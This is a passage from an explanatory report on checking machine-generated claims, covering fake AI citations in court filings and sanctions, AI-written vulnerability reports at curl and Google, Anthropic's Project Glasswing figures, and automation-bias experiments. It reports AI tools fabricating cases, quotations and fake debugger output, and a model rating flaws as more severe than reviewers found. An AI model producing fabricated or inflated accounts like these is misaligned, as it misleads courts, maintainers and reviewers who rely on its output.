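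A firm that keeps a record of each check can produce it if a judge asks. The Sixth Circuit ordered the Tennessee lawyers to supply a copy of every case they had cited, highlight the passages they had quoted and explain how they had checked the briefs. When they claimed confidentiality, Judge Bush replied that answering would not require them to reveal legal advice or private notes.

### Rules for signers, firms and opponents

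Since 15 June 2026, Florida's Rule 2.515 has provided that anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to people without a lawyer and that penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The wording plainly covers invented cases and seems to cover invented quotations. It is less clear whether a lawyer has "accurately cited" a real case that doesn't support the point.

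The rule applies regardless of who or what wrote the document. It replaced various local orders in Florida that required filers to disclose or certify their use of AI. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered a similar certification, which would have had filers declare either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after several commenters argued that existing duties were enough. Such a certification depends on what the signer knows, and Mason would probably have declared in good faith that nobody had used AI. Under Florida's wording, he would still have had to make sure that *Mack* existed.

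In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) puts more weight on supervision within the firm. It added material on AI to its supervision guidance in June 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Solicitors Regulation Authority highlights concern over AI-generated inaccuracies and breaches of confidentiality*, and published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, on 17 August. The Law Gazette reported that the SRA had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. The notice explains that the SRA sets standards but does not prescribe exactly how firms should meet them. A small firm can therefore design its own procedure, but a firm could also adopt a policy that demands careful review without assigning it to anyone.

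English judges had already referred firms to the regulator. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research without checking it. The High Court called this a "lamentable failure", according to BIICL's *AI Fabricated Citations and the Legal Profession*. It found no evidence that he had knowingly tried to mislead the court, so it did not hold him in contempt.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover machine output that a party offers as evidence, not citations in a brief. If no expert witness presented the output, the judge would have to apply the reliability standard for expert testimony. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and it could not take effect before December 2027 on the usual timetable.

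Some American judges now also expect the opposing lawyer to catch fake citations. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed the fakes. A Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the cases his opponent cited, but did not penalize him. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes both cases and quotes an ethics specialist, Thomas Wilkinson, who sees a "slippery slope" in punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate.

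Opponents are well suited to checking a filing because they understand the dispute and gain from finding a mistake. Opposing lawyers flagged the errors in both the Chicago and Tennessee cases. But their clients must pay for this work, and a party without a lawyer may be unable to do it. Judges can shift the cost. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a case where the court made the filing lawyers and their firms pay for the time the defendant's lawyers had spent identifying the fakes.

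### Fake cases in a judge's order

In a California dispute over custody of a dog, two fake cases ended up in a court order after neither side's lawyer checked them. A lawyer for Leslie Ann Munoz cited the cases in a letter. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, answered the letter without noticing they were fake, then drafted an order that cited them as real. The judge adopted it.

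Torres appealed because the judge had relied on fake law. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order. Two lawyers and a judge could each have looked up the cases. By the end the citations had a court's authority, which gave later readers less reason to doubt them.

Judges and their clerks have also run into trouble with AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* mentions. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports a December 2025 survey of federal judges in which 61.6% of the 112 respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work and 45.5% said their court had provided no training. The researchers had approached 502 judges, so those interested in AI may be overrepresented. Rule 11 applies to the people who file documents,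 not to judges who sign orders. According to *The AI Sanction Wave*, no court has ruled on how judges must verify AI output.

### Do penalties deter?

Rodriguez argues that the growing number of cases shows that Rule 11 does not deter lawyers well enough, and Bush reasoned the same way about small fines. The growth is weaker evidence for this than it seems. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 by early October 2026, a yearly rate about 2.2 times that of 2025. If lawyers' use of AI and the share of the resulting fakes that courts noticed had each grown by 50%, the count would have risen by about that much even if lawyers checked just as carefully. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so nobody can calculate what share of them contain errors.

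The cost of checking is a better reason to doubt that small fines work. At $300 an hour, all the work in the table would cost about $3,500, more than the median penalty of $3,000. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the full check even if certain to be caught. The first two checks would cost about $440, so that lawyer would do them if the chance of being caught with a fake were above 15%. Fines of this size might persuade lawyers to look up their cases but not to read them.

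Oregon's state appeals court has a schedule of fines with a similar bias. ComplexDiscovery reports fines of $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation, but mentions none for misrepresenting a real case. One lawyer with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations owed $16,500, but the court reduced this to $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures.

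A heavier penalty makes the full check worthwhile at a lower chance of being caught. If a fake cost its signer $50,000, a 7% chance would be enough. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama lawyer whom a federal court suspended for three months and ordered, with his firm, to pay more than $47,000 in fees. Such amounts remain unusual, and courts often go easier on people who confess. Elrod wrote that the Fifth Circuit would probably have imposed less if the lawyer in its case had been candid. This leniency encourages lawyers to correct the record, but it also reduces the penalty for careless filing by those who plan to apologise.

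Rule 11's "safe harbour" involves a similar trade-off. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the filer and wait 21 days. A filer who withdraws the faulty document in that time avoids the motion. Rodriguez proposes removing this protection for hallucinated law. Lawyers would then have more reason to check before filing, but less reason to withdraw a fake citation quickly.

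None of these changes would do much about people without lawyers, who make up 59% of the American entries. They have no licence to lose, many cannot pay a large fine, and many may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Courts could check these people's filings by running the lookup themselves when a document arrives and returning any citation the software cannot find. But in the Fifth Circuit case, the lookup would have caught none of the 21 errors. A search for the quoted words would have caught 16, leaving five that someone could find only by reading.

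## Software vulnerability reports: proof on demand and a queue of human reviewers

A programmer can often test a claim about software by running the software, which is not possible with a claim about a court opinion. A *vulnerability* report claims that a program contains a mistake an attacker could use to do harm. Anyone can send one to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after the code, and many organisations pay *bug bounties* for valid reports. Finding a flaw used to take a lot of skilled work, which kept the number of reports down. A language model now does most of that work for the sender, but the maintainers still have to check the result.

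### A year at curl

curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, runs in perhaps 30 billion phones, cars, games consoles and other installations. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, talked about AI-written reports at the FOSDEM conference in early 2026, and Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, covered the talk for the news site LWN.

Until January 2026, curl paid between $500 for a minor vulnerability and $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. In May 2025 he wasted far too much time on a report that blamed a nonexistent curl function. The report included test code and a fake debugger session (a record of what a program is doing when it fails).

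Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. He added a form that asked senders whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning senders failed because they could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

In his weekly email *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, Stenberg described seven reports that had arrived within sixteen hours. Some identified real bugs, but none identified a vulnerability. The team had received 20 reports in just over two weeks. At the end of the month the project stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the platform it used to receive them. GitHub, where the project keeps its code, was a poor substitute, so in March it returned to HackerOne without restoring the payments.

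In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that junk reports were no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as in 2024. Removing the money may have helped, but Stenberg mainly credited better tools. He told Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, that HackerOne had done almost nothing new and that many other projects had seen the same change.

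Although the confirmation rate had returned to normal, the team's workload had grown. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. At the same confirmation rate, the team had four to five times as many vulnerabilities to fix and reports to reject. Stenberg said in his October talk that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*).

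In July curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. curl assigns its own entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose rules require a response to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg said the organisation above curl in the scheme could handle an emergency. None arose, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from the pause.

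The team could not ignore the flood of reports, because some identified serious flaws. curl brought a release forward to 14 October after one report revealed a high-severity vulnerability. The project had published only two others at that level since 2021. The same release was due to fix 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

On 5 November a scanning service run by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once to the curl project, which had asked to join the service. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, lists the maintainers' verdicts: five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports of things that were not bugs, and one report that had the problem backwards and proposed a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about.

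Earlier in 2026, about 43% of reports described ordinary bugs. If the share of vulnerabilities stayed near 15%, roughly four reports in ten were neither bugs nor vulnerabilities, even though Stenberg considers fabricated reports practically extinct. Many of these were probably duplicates or misunderstandings of the documentation. The team also now demands more before it calls something a low-severity vulnerability, which partly explains why it confirmed only 11% of the November batch. By then it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, although in April Stenberg had expected closer to 50 for the whole year.

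### From candidate to fix

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that uses a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 *open-source* projects, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, describes how a finding reaches the people who can fix it.

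A finding starts as a *candidate*, which is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model reports. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If the flaw is real and nobody has fixed it, the maintainers receive a detailed report. They normally have 90 days to write a *patch*, a correction to the code, before the details become public.

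Other candidates go straight to the maintainers without outside review. In May, Anthropic (2026) described these direct reports on its dashboard of totals as sent at the maintainers' request. By November, a request was only one of the reasons for sending them. The table compares the May figures with those Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
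| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the November figures include findings from other Claude models. A May post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list clarified that Anthropic calls a finding "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers. The finding may not yet be public.

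The outside firms' review is a human gate, but 63% of the reports that maintainers had received by November bypassed it. The 94.2% figure therefore applies to the findings that the firms reviewed, not to the reports that maintainers received. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report everything that reviewers confirm.

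### Real flaws with inflated ratings

By May the model had rated 6,202 of its candidates as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) as high or critical. The remaining claims included 165 that were false and about three times as many, 493, that described real flaws less serious than the model had rated them.

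A reviewer can confirm that a crash is real by reproducing it. To rate its severity, the reviewer must also know who could trigger it, whether anybody uses the software in that way, and what the software is meant to protect. Maintainers usually know this better than an outside firm does. A reader who has just watched the program crash may too readily accept the report's claim that the bug is "critical".

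The two judgements also lead to different actions. If a flaw is real, somebody should fix it eventually. Its severity determines whether the team drops other work to fix it, as curl did in October. If a reviewer only marks a report "valid", the sender's severity rating stands, and the maintainers may rush out a release for a minor problem.

In the November batch at curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but the maintainers considered only five of the problems vulnerabilities. The 91% is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because, for example, the affected code is rarely reachable. The curl batch is a harsh test, because the model had rated 44 of the 45 findings low and the team had just raised its standards. But it shows that very few reports may be vulnerabilities that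 matter even when more than 90% are true positives.

Even curl's maintainers find it hard to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. In April the team confirmed a vulnerability, then decided the same afternoon that it was an ordinary bug, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. A security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits later spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues. The project was treating one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

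Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) usefully lists separate severity ratings from the model, the outside firm and the maintainer, so a later reader can see where they disagree. It would also help if the firms rated each finding before seeing the model's rating, but Anthropic does not say whether they do.

### Was the assessed set a fair sample?

Anthropic used the 62.4% to estimate that its existing candidates contained nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The estimate assumes that the 4,450 high-rated candidates not yet assessed resemble the 1,752 already assessed, but Anthropic does not describe the assessed ones as a random sample. If reviewers started with the clearest cases and only 40% of the rest were high or critical, the total would be about 2,900.

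Later reviews offer some reassurance that the findings are real, though not about their severity. Between May and November, the firms reviewed another 4,476 findings and confirmed 95.7% of them. If they had picked the easy cases first, the rate should have fallen, but it rose. Better models or better filtering before review could also explain the rise, and reviewers who confirm nearly everything may become less watchful.

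Less is known about the lower-rated candidates. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity, so the model's own rating determines which ones get reviewed first. In May, nearly all the reviewed findings came from the 6,202 that the model had rated high or critical. Only roughly 150 of the other 16,817, or about 1%, were reviewed. If the model had underrated 2% of those 16,817, they would include more than 300 serious vulnerabilities, almost all unreviewed. Checking a random sample of lower-rated candidates would show how often the model underrates serious vulnerabilities.

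### Outside critics

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was unconvinced by the May update. He found it odd that maintainers had patched almost nothing, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

Anthropic's update said the number of patches was low because many reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others were overloaded. The first reason is now weaker, because all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May had passed 90 days by late August. Even if every patch counted in November was for one of those reports, about 60% of them would still have had no recorded patch. Some of the remaining reports were probably duplicates, which need no patch of their own, and others may have been quietly fixed, but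 overload now seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger and 247 that were withdrawn or duplicates (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). These counts led him to question the true-positive rate, which Anthropic then gave as 91.4%.

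That comparison is weaker than it looks. Fixes take months, so a low count of them is poor evidence of how many reports are true. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details or learns that somebody had already reported the flaw. The 247 withdrawn entries made up 9% of the ledger, which would not be an alarming error rate even if all of them were false.

Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue a security advisory, so this group probably leaves out many reports they considered trivial, and the gap across all findings could be wider. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched while the ledger listed 202, and he suspected that Anthropic had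 let AI compile the records with too little human review.

Anthropic seems not to have answered either critic directly. In its notes on the November update, it did acknowledge a related problem, that many of its reported findings were duplicates of its own other findings. It stopped counting the duplicates, which lowered three of its totals. Garrity had found only two entries marked as duplicates, so most of them were unmarked in the earlier records. In the notes, Anthropic does not explain the difference between 421 and 202.

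The ledger answers part of Schneier's complaint. Before maintainers hear about a finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash* of it, a short code computed from the full description. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. This proves what the company claimed at the time, but not that the claim was correct. Outsiders need the full details to check that, and they get them only after the disclosure window closes.

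### Making the claimant prove it

In his October talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000. The sender would have paid about nine cents per finding and the reviewer about $36. A sender who can pass on findings unchecked has little reason to stop.

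In 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub began to judge reports to its bug bounty programme more strictly. A complete report must include a working *proof of concept*, a demonstration that triggers the flaw and shows what an attacker could achieve. A report that only argues that something "could lead to" harm is incomplete. GitHub allows senders to use AI but holds them responsible for checking its output. It closes reports of problems on its published list of exclusions, and the sender's reputation score on HackerOne may fall.

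Requiring a demonstration moves the first and most tedious part of the checking to the person making the claim. The maintainer can run the demonstration instead of working out from several pages of prose how a failure might occur. The maintainer does have to run it, because a printed record of a successful test can be fabricated like any other text. The fake report that fooled Stenberg in 2025 included both test code and a debugger session.

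The time this saves depends on what is wrong with the reports. Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to assess a report and 15 minutes to run a proof, and drops any report whose proof fails. The table shows two invented batches of 100 reports.

| Batch of 100 reports | Proofs that work | Hours without the rule | Hours with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fabricated | 34 | 400 | 161 |
| Mostly accurate | 95 | 400 | 405 |

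The rule cuts the work by 60% in the first batch but saves none in the second, because nearly every report passes and the maintainer still has to assess it. Within a few months, curl went from something like the first batch to something like the second.

Proofs have also become easier to build. This used to be a hard part of a researcher's job, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". A maintainer can still trust a working demonstration because it triggers the failure, however little effort it took to produce. But researchers no longer have to put in the effort that used to make them think twice before sending a report.

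Running a proof cannot settle whether the behaviour is a security problem. GitHub often receives reports that are technically accurate but mistake what the site is supposed to prevent. For example, a sender can demonstrate that a user who chooses to download a malicious project and run its code will suffer harm, but GitHub's answer is that the user decided to trust the project. At curl, Stenberg sees AI tools produce working proofs by combining options in ways that no real application would, so fixing those problems as emergencies would protect nobody.

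A proof also can't show that a report is new. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that duplicates had made its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools, so maintainers could receive several sound proofs of a flaw and learn nothing after the first.

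A missing or failed proof also does not show that a claim is false. The sender may have used a different version of the software, or the flaw may depend on timing and appear only occasionally. Rejecting reports outright for lack of a working proof is safe when most reports are fabricated, but a plausible report of a serious flaw should be held while someone asks the sender for more information.

Torvalds wants people who use AI to send a patch along with the report. That would shift more work to the sender, but somebody still has to check the patch. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company 1Password tested AI-written patches and found that 49.3% left open at least one way to attack the flaw. A few introduced new security problems. In curl's November batch, some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but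 more often a maintainer had to write the fix.

GitHub has also started to sort reports by who sends them. In July GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only programme for researchers with a record of good work, who get faster responses and payments from $1,000 for a low-severity flaw to $30,000 or more for a critical one. A track record is hard to fake quickly, so requiring one restores some of the effort that AI removed from submitting a report. The programme also helps keep experienced researchers. Shubham Shah, a security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, was losing interest in programmes that treated his reports like those of someone with no credibility. However, a newcomer with a critical finding waits in the slower queue.

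### When reports outrun reviewers

Between May and November, Anthropic's list of candidates grew by an average of 91 a day. The outside firms reviewed 27 a day, and another 13 a day went to maintainers unreviewed. The number of candidates that nobody outside Anthropic had seen therefore rose from about 20,000 to more than 28,000. Part of the increase may come from counting more models, but Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace.

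Claims lose value while they wait for review. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws in the ledger before Anthropic told them. In June VulnCheck had raised the worse possibility that attackers would find some of the waiting flaws first. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the review queue, but it would add to the backlog of the maintainers who receive confirmed findings. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to write patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

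Slower reporting relieves maintainers only if nobody else finds the same flaws. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, said in a comment quoted by Elektroniktidningen that projects were giving up on *embargoes*, which keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready. He considers them pointless for vulnerabilities that widely available tools can find, because somebody else may publish the same flaw the next day.

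curl has partly followed this reasoning. Since 26 October it has asked people to post reports of low and medium severity in public and to send only high and critical ones privately. Over the last few years, the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high, so this moves most of the queue into the open. Outsiders can now help to assess reports and look for gaps in the fixes before a release. Attackers can read the reports too and get slightly longer to use them, which is why Stenberg limits the practice to flaws that do little damage.

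Under this rule the sender first estimates the severity, so a sender who underrates a critical flaw would disclose it publicly. Stenberg considers the risk small because researchers almost never understate their findings. That habit developed partly because bounties paid more for severe flaws, and it may weaken as models assign the ratings and bounties no longer reward high ones. Unsure senders can still submit privately and let the team decide.

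To shorten the queue, the maintainers have adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability. They can't refuse minor ones, because if the project declines to list a genuine vulnerability in the CVE catalogue, the sender can appeal and another organisation may list it anyway.

CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that in March the team running Google's reward programme for open-source software complained about hallucinated details in reports and about bugs with little effect on security. The team began to require stronger proof for some classes of report, such as a reproduction in Google's automated testing service. Google's Chrome browser programme later asked for little more than a demonstration that a bug exists, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026).

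On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty programme. It blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* notes that the change does not affect reports already submitted or reports about the supply chain, meaning the outside components and tools that go into Google's software. Google still accepts reports of some product flaws through its cloud programme.

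Google's complaint seems to contradict Stenberg, who says junk reports are gone. Google still paid for reports and curl did not, so the two may have attracted different senders. They may also mean different things by a bad report. Stenberg uses "slop" for claims that are wrong or misleading. About 85% of the reports curl received in April were not vulnerabilities, and an organisation that counted all of those as invalid could have made the same complaint as Google. Google has not published a breakdown of its reports that would explain the difference. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, points out that the company had spent much of the year promoting AI as a way to find more bugs.

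Closing the queue stops all false reports, but it also stops true ones unless the sender takes them elsewhere. Google at least offered alternatives. If the report that led to curl's October release had arrived in July, the sender would have found a notice asking them to come back in August.

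## Experiments on people who check machine claims

The security firms that review Anthropic's findings confirm about 94% of them as real. A rate that high could mean nearly all the findings are real or that the reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and the review records would look much the same either way. Researchers can tell the difference in an experiment because they decide beforehand which claims are false.

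*Automation bias*, accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, leads to two kinds of mistake, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. One is the *commission error*, such as a doctor following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The other is the *omission error*, such as a radiologist overlooking a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

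Psychologists first described the tendency in aviation, and it appeared in hospitals before they had chatbots. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in 25% of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

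A reviewer who misses a machine's error might have made the same mistake without the machine, so the miss alone does not show automation bias. To measure the bias, researchers need to compare people who see the machine's answer with people who work without it or who get the same answer from a human source. Several well-known experiments lack that comparison.

### Radiologists and doctors given wrong answers

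In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

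| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups were less than three points apart when the suggestions were correct, but 26 points apart when they were wrong. A manager who looked only at cases where the software was right would hardly notice a difference between a novice and an expert, although the expert is much more useful as a check.

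Correct suggestions probably helped some radiologists reach a rating they would not have reached unaided, so part of the drop reflects the loss of that help rather than harm from incorrect suggestions.

The same difficulty affects a trial of physicians in Pakistan. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) registered its protocol in *Trust or Verify?*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They were free to use ordinary reference works and ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

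Half the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. The other half received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six patients. Three doctors then scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the scores.

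| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors planted in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 points. These averages include the three patients whose suggestions were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the unadjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three was about 23 points.

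*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's commentary, cites the trial as evidence that training in AI made no difference. The trial cannot show this because every participant had the training, though it does show that 20 hours were not enough to make wrong advice harmless. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so a physician who ignored the planted errors and reasoned alone might still have scored below one who received the right answer.

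*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline without them. The advice itself therefore caused some of the errors.

Other experiments have asked people to find errors instead of giving a diagnosis. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes for the patient were higher. At that rate, a human gate would miss about 42 of 50 false claims. More experienced doctors might do better, as they did in Dratsch's study of radiologists.

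### A harsh mark from a machine

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated the effect of the advice from the effect of its source. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, told some that a colleague had marked it and others that an AI had, and asked them for their own mark. A list beside the exercise stated which of its five answers were correct. The 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh when four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient when one was correct and the fair mark was 2.

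| Mark the teacher saw | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh marks, the AI label left teachers' final marks further from the fair mark. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. The widely quoted 22% comes from a model that adjusts for the teachers' backgrounds and puts the difference at 0.30 points. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the teachers as less likely to correct the machine, but the researchers measured how far the final marks were from the fair ones, not how many teachers made a correction.

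For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from a gap 0.63 points smaller under the AI label to one 0.41 points larger, so it does not by itself rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues compared the two effects directly and found a significant difference.

The table contains a larger effect unrelated to AI. Teachers who believed a colleague had given the mark ended up about half a point further from the fair mark when that colleague's mark was too lenient. Someone designing a gate for grades might worry more about generous errors than about the machine's label.

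Megalokonomou says people defer to a strict machine because they read its strictness "as competence". In the statistical analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for much of the effect. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

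The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences. The split between harsh and lenient marks also needs replicating, because the public part of the registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes two groups with 600 teachers in total and does not mention the direction of the error.

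Each teacher marked one exercise and could see the correct answers. This design isolates the effect of the label well, but a teacher with 90 essays and no answer list has to find an error before deciding whether to correct it.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to a reviewer's routine work. They paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a statement of one year's emissions in one category, such as those from purchased electricity, and marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves. They counted only the answers to the last seven, four of which were wrong.

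Workers handled about two-thirds of the seven correctly. That is not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting everything. Their catch rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

- They caught 82% of mistyped numbers.
- They caught about 77% of numbers that were in the table but belonged to another year or category.
- They caught 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

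One correct figure also required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers accepted it. This suggests that many of the failures came from difficulty rather than deference, because a worker who trusted the AI would have accepted that figure. The experiment had no group that extracted the figures unaided, so it cannot separate the two causes.

Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. They flagged fewer figures than the other workers, missed more errors and rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra step made workers worse at catching errors, which is the purpose of a gate, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would miss this. Sterz and colleagues had warned that reviewers who must justify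 only their objections have a reason not to object, and having to type one number produced a small effect of that kind.

Offering half the workers a bonus made no difference. The bonus was £0.75 on top of £1.95, and only the most accurate tenth could earn it, so it was worth 7.5p to someone with an average chance of winning. This is weak evidence about what a substantial reward would do, though no reward can give workers knowledge they lack.

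First impressions did not matter either. Workers performed about the same on the last seven figures whether the first three had all been right or all wrong. Three figures may be too few to establish trust (Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions), or people may have formed their level of trust before they started the task.

A week earlier, a survey about AI and automation had measured some of that trust in 1,230 of the workers. Those with less favourable views let fewer wrong figures through and were more accurate overall, even after adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity. Beck and colleagues found that attitude was the strongest predictor of performance. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI.

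Whether sceptics make better reviewers depends partly on how many claims are false. They also rejected more correct figures, but most figures in this experiment were wrong, so a habit of rejecting helped. Suppose that a sceptic catches 70% of false claims and rejects 15% of true ones, while an enthusiast catches 55% and rejects 5%. With four false claims in seven, the sceptic is right 76% of the time and the enthusiast 72%. With one false claim in 20, the sceptic is right 84% of the time and the enthusiast 93%. The sceptic still stops more false claims, which may be worth the extra rejections if a false claim does serious harm.

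### When false claims are rare

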